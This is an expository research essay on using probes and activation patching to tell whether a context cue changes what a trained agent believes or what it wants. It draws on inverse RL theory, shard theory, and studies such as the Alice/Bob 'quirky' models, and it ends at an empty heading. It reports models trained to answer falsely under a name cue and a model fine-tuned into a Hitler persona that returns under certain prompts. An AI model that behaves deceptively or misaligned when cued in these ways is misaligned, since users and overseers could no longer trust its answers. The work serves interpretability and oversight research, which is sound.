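# Telling belief change from drive activation in trained agents by reading their internal representations

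## Why a reversal in behaviour does not show what changed inside the agent

A trained agent is a program that has learned through training how to choose actions. Examples include a neural network that has learned by trial and error to run mazes and a language model that moves through a game by writing its next step. Such agents are often sensitive to context. Offered the same two options, the same agent may choose A under one instruction, name, persona or location and B under another. The input feature that varies while the options stay the same is a *context cue*, and the switch from A to B is a *reversal*.

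The same reversal in behaviour can have different causes. In *belief change*, the cue alters the state of the world that the agent represents, including what its actions would lead to. In *drive activation*, the represented world stays the same, but the cue alters how much weight the agent gives to outcomes when it chooses. A *drive* is a learned tendency to pursue one kind of outcome. The cue may instead trigger an *output rule*, a learned or instructed mapping from cue to response that changes neither the represented world nor the weight given to outcomes. The cause matters because better evidence may correct a reversal that comes from a false belief but will not correct one that comes from a drive.

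### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The agent believes the left door leads to food with probability *p* and otherwise to nothing. The right door leads to water for certain. Food is worth 1 to this agent and water 0.6. If *p* is 0.8, the left door is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the right door 0.6, so the agent goes left.

Now a cue appears, such as a blue light over the doors, and the agent goes right. The light may have lowered *p* to 0.4, perhaps because blue rooms seldom held food during training. Left is then worth 0.4, against 0.6 for right. But the light may instead have raised the worth of water to 0.9, perhaps because water earned more reward in blue rooms. Right then wins with 0.9, although left is still worth 0.8. In both cases, an observer who sees only which door opens records left without the light and right with it.

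In general, the value of an action *a* in a context *c* is

V(a, c) = Σₒ P(o | a, c) × w(o, c)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a, c) is the probability that the agent represents for an outcome if it takes the action, and w(o, c) is the weight that the outcome gets in that context. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Belief change is a change in P; drive activation is a change in w. A choice between the doors reveals only the sign of one number, *p* times the worth of food minus the worth of water, and any combination that makes the number negative fits the reversal equally well. The light could have cut the worth of food to 0.7, which leaves 0.56 against 0.6. It could also have lowered *p* to 0.7 and raised water to 0.75, although neither shift would have turned the agent by itself.

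Measuring how often the agent makes each choice can still fail to show whether its belief or its drive changed. Real agents choose with some randomness, and the frequency of each choice indicates how far apart the values are. Under a standard model, the softmax or logit rule, the chance of going left is 1 / (1 + e^(−D/τ)), where D is the value of left minus the value of right and τ sets how noisy the choice is. With τ at 0.1, the agent goes left on 88 per cent of trials without the light. If *p* drops to 0.4, that falls to 12 per cent. A cue that raised the value of water to 1.0 without changing *p* would give the same D and therefore the same 12 per cent.

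Other kinds of choice can better separate belief from drive. For example, the agent could choose between two bets for the same token, one on food being behind the left door and the other on a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads coming up heads. It should bet on the door if its probability *p* that the food is there is 0.8, and on the coin if *p* is 0.4, however much it values water. This test works only if the token is worth the same to the agent whether or not the food is there. *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* (Drèze, 2018) treats the case where such an assumption fails and the scale of utility differs between states of the world. In standard models, choices then depend only on the product of each state's probability and its utility scale. Halving a state's probability and doubling its utility scale, with matching adjustments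 in the other states, leaves every choice unchanged. Drives whose strength depends on circumstances are an obvious way for the assumption to fail.

### What behaviour can pin down

Two fields have long worked backwards from choices to preferences: inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, and dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both. Each models the agent as moving through states *s*, with value

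Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ V(s′) p(s′ | s, a)

This extends the door formula over time by adding the immediate reward r to the values V of the states s′ that might follow, each weighted by its probability and discounted by a factor β between 0 and 1. Rawat and Rust point out that in both fields, several reward functions can account for the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the intuition that there can be different reasons for doing the same thing.

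The problem gets worse if the agent may be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases, and the paper lists false beliefs among the sources of poor choices. The paper assumes an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent does in every state. Even then, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

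The natural reply is that such planners are silly and that a sensible observer would take the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the account, and on that measure the silly accounts do very well. A planner that ignores reward altogether is about as short as any account can be. So is a greedy planner paired with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for everything else. Worse, any account that a person would find reasonable has a twin of similar length with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues it backwards. (That the reasonable account is longer than the silly ones is a conjecture, which they argue for without proving.)

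In the door example, the planner that ignores reward is a formal version of an output rule, and the reward function built to fit the behaviour amounts to a drive to go right under blue lights. If drives can be that narrow, they can explain any reversal. The theorem allows far stranger planners than most investigators would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that ruling them out requires an assumption about reasonable planning or likely rewards, which observing behaviour cannot supply.

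In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make assumptions more favourable to the observer. They assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility and that the agent maximises it, and ask how much behaviour then reveals about belief. They define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the agent's internal model of the world, such as an 80 per cent chance that a certain decision leads to a certain event. They also assume that the model is right about the effect of every decision in the environment where the agent trained.

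Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments, where the result also depends on blood pressure. In the training environment, treatment 1 gives the good result in 60 per cent of cases and treatment 0 in 40 per cent, so the system picks treatment 1. It then meets patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that agree on every probability in the training environment but differ for these new patients. Under one model, treatment 1 is ahead by 80 per cent to 20, so a system with that model keeps choosing it. Under the other, treatment 0 is ahead by 80 per cent to 40, so the system reverses its choice. The system's earlier behaviour does not show which model it has.

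Behaviour is sometimes more informative. Bellot and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can use an agent's behaviour to rule out at least one decision in a new environment. These conditions are easier to meet when the new situation was already common in training. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues find that if the agent instead pursues a hidden proxy for the utility the observer measures, the observer can infer nothing about its choices in new environments without an assumption connecting the two. In their medical example, they assume that the hidden result is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measured result is good. This narrows the range of possible preferences, but not enough to exclude either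 treatment. Someone who observes a reversal and suspects a drive is in roughly this position, because they suspect that the utility in the new context differs from the old one.

### Why expect more than one drive

Belief change seems the simpler explanation. An agent with a single fixed goal has constant weights, so if its behaviour reverses, its representation of the world must have changed, unless an output rule has taken effect. The main argument for drives comes from shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started on how reinforcement shapes what a network comes to pursue.

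The overview *Shard Theory* explains the mechanism with a baby and a lollipop. Sugar on the tongue sets off a hard-wired reward, which strengthens whatever computations were active just before it. Some of those were responses to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field, so red disks become more likely to set off reaching. Over many rewards, such responses chain together into larger circuits, called shards, each of which steers behaviour when its own inputs are present. Because the reward signal is too crude to single out the one computation that led to it, the learner ends up with many rough proxies for reward. The overview names two competing accounts that would instead leave the agent with a single goal, either because training instils one proxy or because the trained agent always pursues reinforcement itself.

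Its example of a reversal is a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Other shards restrain the drinking shard by steering the person away from anything to do with alcohol. When the person does encounter an alcohol-related input, the drinking shard takes control of their behaviour. On this account, the person can start drinking again without having learned anything new about what a drink would do.

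Shard theory only partly fits the description "many drives, one picture of the world", and this affects what an experiment can show. The simplest shards are circuits that run a rote sequence when some input appears, so they are hard to distinguish from output rules. At the other extreme, shards that negotiated perfectly would together behave much like an agent with one blended utility function. Shards share a world model only to the extent that they share feature detectors, the parts of the network that register what is in the input. A shard with its own detectors represents the world in its own way, and that representation guides behaviour only once the shard is active. In that case, one cue could change the drive and the representation together.

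*Shard Theory* rates the programme as more likely to fail than to succeed. The theory is also compatible with belief change, since an agent with ten drives can still be wrong about where the food is. But a clear case of weights shifting while the world state stays constant would count against a single fixed goal.

### Measuring and editing the inside of a network

The results above limit what an observer can infer from behaviour. With an artificial network, researchers can also examine the computation itself. For each input, the network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at each layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually read activations from the *residual stream*, a running sum that each layer adds to and passes on.

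A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a labelled quantity from activations. For the door agent, an investigator would run many trials, some with food behind the left door and some without, and record the activations *h* just before each choice. They would then fit a vector *u* and a constant *b* so that u·h + b is high when the food is there and low when it is not. They would test the probe on new trials, often using AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random food trial above a random trial without food (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Keeping the probe fixed, they would then switch on the blue light and check whether the probe's output changes.

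That output is a *world-state readout* because the labels were facts about the environment. If the labels instead record how strongly the agent favours an option, the same method gives a *preference readout*. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but leaves open whether the network uses it in choosing and whether the readout counts as a belief.

*Activation patching* tests whether the agent uses a representation to make its choice. The investigator runs the agent without the light and stores its activations, then runs it with the light, replaces some of the new activations with the stored ones, and lets the computation continue. If the agent now goes left, the replaced activations affected the choice. But if the investigator replaces everything in the last layer, the agent will go left whichever hypothesis is true, because the patch includes the decision itself.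 A test for belief change needs a patch that carries the represented world state and as little else as possible.

*Steering*, a cruder and easier method, adds a fixed vector *v* to the activation *h* at some strength α, giving *h* + α*v*, and the investigator observes how behaviour changes. The vector is often the average difference between activations with and without some feature. Researchers have also edited activations to look for shards in a maze-running agent.

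Researchers have begun to use several of these methods on one agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines probes for beliefs, action values inferred by inverse reinforcement learning, and edits to activations. The paper cautions that these measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

### What each explanation predicts

For the blue light, the explanations come apart as follows.

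| Measurement | Belief change | Drive activation | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the world-state readout move? | Yes: *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | No: *p* stays at 0.8 | No: *p* stays at 0.8 |
| Do the outcome weights move? | No | Yes: water rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | No |
| Does restoring the no-cue world state restore the choice? | Yes | No | No |
| Do the values of the actions move? | Yes: left falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | Yes: right rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | No: left is still worth more, and the agent goes right anyway |

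The last row is the most likely to mislead. Suppose a probe shows that the agent's preference has switched from the left door to the right. Both belief change and drive activation predict this switch, because both affect the choice by changing the values of the actions. An output rule changes the choice without changing those values, but a preference readout trained on the agent's choices may well switch too. A shift in action preference therefore can't distinguish between these explanations without a separate measurement of the world state or of the weights.

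The first row also needs care, because an agent can have beliefs about the consequences of its actions as well as the layout of the world. If the light makes the agent represent the left door as jammed, a probe for the food's location will show no change, and the reversal will look like the effect of a drive when a belief about the door caused it. The probe has to cover every belief the cue could plausibly have changed. There is also the opposite risk that, if a shard has its own feature detectors, an active drive will change the world-state readout and be mistaken for a change in belief.

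Drive activation and an output rule give the same answers in the first and third rows, and weights are hard to measure directly. An experimenter can help distinguish the two by putting the water behind the left door and the uncertain food behind the right, with the blue light still on. An agent with a stronger drive for water should now go left, while one that has merely learned to go right under a blue light will still go right.

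## Cues that carry no information about the world

The blue light can reverse the agent's choice by lowering its estimate that the left door leads to food. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a cue that carries no information about the doors. If the choice still reverses, the agent had no good reason to change its beliefs, and a drive or an output rule becomes a more likely explanation.

Call the cue C, the facts that bear on the choice S, and the rest of the input X. The cue is *information-free* if

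I(C; S | X) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when P(S | C, X) = P(S | X), so that the cue adds nothing about S for someone who already has the rest of the input.

The condition "given the rest of the input" matters because other inputs can make a cue informative or redundant. Suppose a word over the doors goes with food on the left in red rooms and food on the right in green rooms. Averaged over all rooms, the word is uninformative, but an agent that can see the room's colour can use the word to locate the food. Conversely, a word that only repeats what a sign already shows carries no information as long as the sign is in view.

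### How a meaningless word becomes evidence

The definition has to hold in training as well as in the test, because training is where the agent learned what goes with what. Suppose half the training rooms had the made-up word "zup" over the doors, in these proportions:

| | Food behind left door | No food behind left door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zup" over the doors | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| No word | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
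| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The chance of food on the left is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4 with the word and 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 without it. The word carries about 0.12 bits of information about the food, out of the 0.97 bits needed to remove all uncertainty. If the experimenter places the word at random in the test rooms, its mutual information with the food there is zero. But an agent that learned the training proportions will still lower *p* from 0.8 to 0.4 when it sees the word, and go right. This is belief change, although the belief is wrong in the test. The word would carry no information in training only if both rows were 0.30 and 0.20.

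Nobody can draw up this table for an ordinary word and a large language model. Even names such as Alice and Bob have a long history in the training text. A made-up word is safer, but further training can give it a history too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky advice under system prompts containing an invented token, then tested it with the default prompt and three new prompts, none containing the token. Before the fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was the same under all four prompts, at most 2 per cent. Afterwards, every new prompt raised the rate. An experimenter therefore has to ask what accompanied both the cue and similar cues in training.

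Pairing a cue with a behaviour, though, does not always make the behaviour depend on the cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a technique in which developers add a prompt during fine-tuning so that the model shows the trained behaviour only when the prompt is present. Prompts that described the behaviour worked, but one with an unrelated meaning did not. An agent may therefore have learned less from a cue than the table of joint probabilities would allow.

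### Information about which answer training rewarded

A cue can carry information about the state of the environment, such as where the food is, or about the results of actions, such as whether a door will jam. A cue that carries neither kind of information can still indicate which answer training rewarded.

Suppose the blue light is unrelated to what the rooms contain or how the doors work, but during training the trainer gave a point for choosing food in ordinary rooms and for choosing water in blue ones. An agent with the single fixed goal of earning points will go left without the light and right with it. It values a point equally in both cases, but the light changes its belief about which door earns one. As with the jammed door, a probe for the food's location would not detect this change in belief, so the reversal would be mistaken for a drive.

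This confound is hard to avoid, because rewarding water in blue rooms is also the obvious way to train a drive for water that blue light activates. If the light had been independent of food, outcomes and reward throughout training, the agent would have had little reason to respond to it, and a reversal would probably come from the light's resemblance to some other cue. One remedy is to change the reward after training so that points no longer depend on the light, teach the agent this, and then offer the doors again. An agent that pursues points should stop reversing, whereas one with a drive for water should continue. The experimenter could also add a probe for the reward the agent expects from each door.

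Language models can learn to use a prompt as a cue for which kind of answer training required. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler, with an added prompt meant to explain away the unusual answers. In one evaluation, the behaviour returned nearly 100 per cent of the time under certain prompts, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without the added prompt. When the training prompt was worded differently, the behaviour returned only under system prompts very close to that wording.

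The same doubt applies to milder cues. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a language model's preferences between countries depend on the type of text it is writing, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Paraphrasing the instructions shifted the preferences far less than changing the type of text, so the exact wording is not the main cause. A request for a Reddit post carries no information about the countries, but it does suggest what sort of answer readers expect. A model with one fixed goal, to give the expected answer, could therefore reverse its stated preference in response to that request.

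### Descriptions that leak information

Psychologists met a similar problem in research on framing, where two descriptions of the same option lead people to different choices. For example, people are more likely to accept a medical treatment with "an 80% survival rate" than one with "a 20% mortality rate". Each description implies the other, so the difference in choices looks like a pure change of preference. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that the right standard is *information equivalence*, not logical equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

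The argument is a short application of Bayes' rule. Let K be some relevant condition, and suppose speakers are more likely to use description "A" when K holds. Then

P(K | "A") / P(not K | "A") = [P("A" | K) / P("A" | not K)] × [P(K) / P(not K)]

The first ratio on the right is above 1, so hearing "A" raises the odds of K.

Speakers do choose their words in this way. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent of participants described the result by the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour on their die, but only 36 per cent did if it was the common one. A listener who otherwise thinks the two kinds of dice equally likely, on hearing that black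 came up three times out of six, should assign a probability of 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70 per cent, to the die with one black side. On hearing that white came up three times, the listener should assign that die a probability of 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or 21 per cent.

Listeners respond to such hints. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty glass and asked them to pour water from one into the other. Participants who were asked for "a half-empty cup" handed over the glass that had started full more often than those who were asked for "a half-full cup". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that labelling ground beef "75% lean" may imply that beef is typically less lean.

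If framing effects come from information leaked by the speaker's choice of frame, they should shrink when the listener has reason to distrust the speaker. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. The effect was consistently smaller when the speaker and listener were competitors. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced it only occasionally, which suggests that telling an agent its cue was random may not be enough to remove the cue's effect.

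In experiments on language models, too, a cue meant to be uninformative can carry information. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) showed models 18 good and 8 bad acts by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad by members of another. Because the ratios are identical, they treat an even split between the communities as the neutral baseline when the model picks a teammate. Most of the nine models favoured the larger community significantly. But the larger sample is stronger evidence that good acts are common. An observer who starts with a uniform prior over each community's rate of good acts would expect a rate of 19/28, or 67.9 per cent, from the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, from the smaller. The difference is small, but an agent that always takes the better option would choose the larger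 community every time.

Cues in shopping tasks also differ in how much information they carry. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models chose a premium product 248 per cent more often when the purchase was a special treat than when it was a normal one, and 36 per cent more often when the payment came from a gift card instead of a checking account. The word "treat" indicates what the buyer wants. The source of the money comes closer to carrying no information, though it may still hint at the occasion.

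### Randomising the cue

The first control is to assign the cue at random, independently of the state of the world. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can also run the same input twice, once with the cue and once without, so that the facts match exactly. In the door example, each arrangement of food and water would appear both with and without the cue.

The position of the options needs the same treatment. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that all six language models tested chose substantially different options when the researchers reordered a multiple-choice list. If the cue always appears with the same option order, its effect can't be separated from the effect of position. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* controls for this by balancing the order of the two countries across 20 repeats of each comparison.

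### A placebo of equal length and style

Adding a cue also adds text, and extra text can change a choice whatever it contains. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports that a model that read about 18,700 tokens of prompt, including candidate solutions to a problem, did worse than one that solved the problem afresh. A placebo prompt of similar length, with solutions to unrelated problems instead, reproduced much of the loss, and the remaining difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The placebo's content also affected the answers, as 104 of its 192 wrong outputs matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

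Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, show why the placebo matters for reversals. They had eight models make 24 everyday organisational decisions, each between a more cautious and a less cautious action. After reading accounts of defects or delays, the models took the less cautious action in 0.5 to 39.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. After accounts of reliable performance, the range was 58.9 to 82.7 per cent, so every model's majority choice reversed. But it may be reasonable to expect more trouble after reading about failures, so these reversals could be belief change.

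For a separate set of preference questions, Zheng and colleagues used real Reddit opinions and added neutral passages, both on and off topic, as a placebo. On working arrangements, neutral text alone raised the preference for remote work by 7.87 percentage points. Without the placebo, they would have attributed some of that shift to the opinions favouring remote work. The 27.83-point gap between opposing opinions on this topic does not depend on the baseline, because it compares the opinions directly with each other.

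Their shopping experiment has a firmer standard, because the prompt gave every price and specification the model needed to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of packaging and appearance therefore carried no information about the right answer. Yet a favourable review of the wrong product raised the probability of the model choosing it by 19.24 points, and a critical review raised it by 17.10 points. A false belief that the product looked good, or a stronger drive for good looks, would predict a much larger gap between praise and criticism. The result fits an output rule that favours whatever the prompt mentions. It also fits leakage, since people usually review a product because it is under consideration.

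Some placebos are less empty than their name suggests. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked language models to judge pairs of summaries while varying the labels attached to them. They call a judge *cue-invariant* if

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

where r is its ranking, X the texts and C the labels. One condition used credible but uninformative badges, and Tapwal and colleagues found that both labels and badges substantially drew judgements towards the cue. A badge can be uninformative in the experiment and still have gone with quality in the training text, as "zup" went with missing food. For a persona prompt, a prompt without a persona is a better placebo than a badge of this kind, and for an emotional sentence, a neutral one.

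### An informative cue for comparison

A probe whose readout doesn't change under an empty cue may be insensitive. The experiment therefore needs a positive control, a cue that carries evidence and should change both the world-state readout and the choice. The positive control failed in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), where two language models made decisions with real explanations, placebo explanations or none. They were right 47.9, 45.8 and 45.0 per cent of the time respectively, and none of the differences was significant. Because real explanations had no clear effect, the null result for the placebo is weak evidence about how the models treat empty text.

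Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) provide a more successful informative condition in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter language model trained for forecasting, which reads a question and some news articles, reasons in text, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is correct. In one experiment, they removed the articles one at a time from 354 questions, for 1,303 comparisons. In another, they inserted a misleading article, written by a second language model, into each of 489 questions. They compared the shift in the stated probability with the shift in the output of a probe trained on the forecaster's activations to predict whether its answer would prove correct (AUROC 0.747).

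Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in stated probability, where 1 would mean identical ordering. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6 per cent of cases. The probe also detected effects that did not show up in the written reasoning. Of the 460 removals that moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, 107 changed the reasoning no more than ordinary sampling variation would. In those cases the probe still moved by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the right direction 78.5 per cent of the time.

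This is good evidence that an internal readout can follow real changes in evidence, but it does not directly calibrate a world-state probe, because the study's probe estimates whether the forecaster's answer is correct. If a misleading article changes the answer from one city to another, the readout concerns a different claim. Sarfati and colleagues also reran the original prompts to measure random variation, but this does not separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of losing text. Replacing an article with an irrelevant one of the same length would separate them.

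### Checking the world-state readout

A cue that carries no information about the world gives a reasonable agent no reason to change its beliefs, but a trained network may change them anyway. Zheng and colleagues asked models to accept or reject false claims about wind energy after reading passages about unrelated everyday activities. Acceptance of the false claims rose in all five models. It rose by 14.22 points more than acceptance of matching true statements, though acceptance of the true statements started at about 89 per cent and had less room to rise. The models' answers alone don't show whether the passages changed what the models represented as true or only made them more ready to accept a claim.

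The experimenter therefore has to check that the world-state readout does not change when the cue is present. For the linear probe u·h + b, a cue that shifts the activations from *h* to *h* + δ changes the readout by u·δ. Some of that change may come from the extra text and have nothing to do with food or doors, and the experimenter can use the placebo to estimate that part.

Training the probe on examples without the cue is safer than training it on examples where the cue appears at random. Random cues could teach the probe to ignore the cue, but if the cue does lower the agent's estimate of food on the left, a probe trained to match the true location can learn to subtract that effect. The readout would then miss a real belief change. After training without the cue, the probe's output can be compared under the placebo, the informative cue and the information-free cue.

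## Probing the represented world state while behaviour reverses

Researchers can train a language model to answer a question correctly when the prompt contains one name and incorrectly when it contains another. The facts are the same in both cases, so the world state read from the model's internal representations should change with the answer only if the name changed the model's beliefs.

The *transfer design* checks whether a probe's readout changes when the model's behaviour reverses. The experimenter trains the probe on examples where the model answers truthfully, then applies it without further training to examples where a cue makes the model answer falsely. The useful test cases are those where the true answer and the model's answer differ. On those cases, an AUROC near 1 against the truth means the readout follows the facts, and an AUROC near 0 means it follows the output.

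A score near 1 is easier to interpret than a score near 0. In the probe's training data, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned to predict either. If it later follows the facts, giving a score near 1, the activations must still contain information about them. A score near 0 means the probe follows the model's output, either because the model's representation of the world may have changed or because the probe may have been predicting the output all along.

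### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for this purpose. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as arithmetic, geography and the tone of product reviews. Each dataset has one set of correct answers and another that follows a faulty rule. The faulty rule for addition adds one to the first digit of the correct result, so it accepts 31 + 21 = 62 and rejects 31 + 21 = 52. One of the geography rules puts a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

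Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each dataset separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The base models were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed the faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

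The experimenters then trained seven kinds of linear probe on Alice prompts and applied them to Bob prompts. The most accurate kind used *contrast pairs*. For each prompt, they appended each of the two possible answers in turn, recorded the activations both times, and used both sets together as input to a logistic regression.

To put the results on a common scale, they calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

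PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

Every AUROC here measures how well a probe predicts the correct answers. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. Both probes use final-layer activations. A transferred probe scores 1 if it predicts the correct answers in Bob's contexts as well as the ceiling probe does in Alice's, and 0 if it does no better than the floor probe.

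The contrast-pair probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap. With an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.89, that is an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe still recovered 75 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.79. The datasets on capital cities and book authors add little, because their floors and ceilings are so close that the formula divides by a number near zero. For capitals, the same probe's PGR in the harder test was −1.03.

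Mallen and colleagues also trained a probe on the correct answers in Bob's own contexts and tested it on hard questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe under Alice. The truth was therefore almost as easy to decode under Bob as under Alice. This result does not show transfer, because the probe was trained on correct answers for Bob's prompts.

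Mallen and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers in his contexts did not follow the model's output in Alice's contexts either. The researchers interpret both results as evidence of *context-independent knowledge*, meaning that the network represents each character's answer whichever name is in the prompt. On that reading, the network still represents the true answer in Bob's contexts and Bob's wrong answer in Alice's.

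### Whether the model needed the truth anyway

Some of this persistence is unsurprising. Bob's rule for addition starts from the true sum, so a model that applies the rule properly has to compute the sum first. The arithmetic prompts also put the name after the equation, and these models process text from left to right, so what they compute while processing the equation cannot depend on the name.

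Neither point explains the result for the dataset that asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. There the name comes first, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". The model could have given Bob's answer without working out how the sentences were related, yet the contrast-pair probe recovered 98 per cent of the gap. This is better evidence that the cue did not change how the model represented the facts.

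The training method may have helped preserve those facts. The same network had to keep answering correctly for Alice, and LoRA makes only a limited change to it. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery on the harder test fell from 76 to 69 per cent (an average that excludes the largest model). They also caution that their models, unlike ordinary language models, did not have to fit many characters' knowledge into the same limited space.

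### Choosing a layer

The probes transferred best in middle layers. Early layers held little information. In later layers the probes became less predictable, and some tracked the model's output. One would expect this if late activations increasingly encode the answer the model is about to give. Under Alice that answer is also the true one, so a probe trained there could learn to track either the truth or the model's output.

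Mallen and colleagues therefore used the *earliest informative layer*, the first layer *l* for which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC_max is the best score at any layer. If the best layer scores 0.90, for instance, the rule takes the first layer that scores at least 0.88. All the scores come from held-out examples in the training context, so the experimenter does not need to know the right answers under Bob. The rule is not wholly independent of the transfer results, though, since they proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better in these same models.

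### From single answers to a list of facts

A probe for one yes-or-no question gives a narrow view of what a model represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes to read facts about small invented worlds from a network, such as whether a chest contained a key. But the number of possible facts grows quickly as a world gets larger. With 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, there are 4,260 ways to pair a person with an attribute.

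In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) dealt with this by reading the parts of each fact separately and then joining them. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions. The model reads a passage that gives the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people, and the probe has to recover all six facts from the activations.

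The first step uses a *domain probe* for each category. The country probe, for example, has one vector for each of the 16 countries. Each vector is the average activation for that country minus the average across all 16. At each position in the text, the probe takes the dot product of the activation with every vector and outputs the country with the highest product, or nothing if no product passes a threshold.

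From "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", the domain probes recover two names and two countries, but not who lives where. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that the activation for a word is roughly the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for what it goes with:

Z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b_E(1)  and  Z(Peru) = f(Peru) + b_A(1)

Z(Laura) = f(Laura) + b_E(2)  and  Z(Italy) = f(Italy) + b_A(2)

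The *f* terms encode the meaning of each word, and the *b* terms encode the *binding*, which links a person (E) to an attribute (A). Feng and colleagues proposed that a matrix H matches the binding terms, so that b_E(1)ᵀ H b_A(1) is high and b_E(1)ᵀ H b_A(2) is low.

To find H, they first erased the binding by moving both names' binding parts to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. This left the model with a 50 per cent chance of guessing the right country. Next they shifted Greg's activation by a vector *x* and Peru's by a vector *y*, shifted Laura's and Italy's the opposite way, and asked the model where each person lived. The probability of a correct answer rises only if *x* and *y* match under H, so the second derivative of that probability, taken once with respect to *x* and once with respect to *y*, estimates H. The 50 strongest directions of this matrix, out of 5,120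 dimensions, form the *binding subspace*.

### The swap test

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this subspace. In passages about three people, they exchanged only the subspace components of two names' activations, at every layer. If the subspace carries only binding, the model should swap those two people's countries and leave the third person's unchanged.

Fifty dimensions were enough to swap the binding without also swapping the names themselves, which random subspaces of any size failed to do. The method also worked for swaps involving a third person, even though Feng and colleagues had derived the subspace from passages about only two people. A competing method searched directly for a subspace that allowed swaps, but it did not generalise to those between the second and third people.

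This is activation patching on a small part of the state, and it shows that the model uses the binding subspace when it answers, at least in ordinary passages.

The complete *propositional probe* attaches each country, food and occupation to the name with the most similar activation in the binding subspace. On passages built from a simple template, it recovered exactly the right six facts 97 per cent of the time. It never did so when a random subspace was used instead.

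### Three cues that distort the answers

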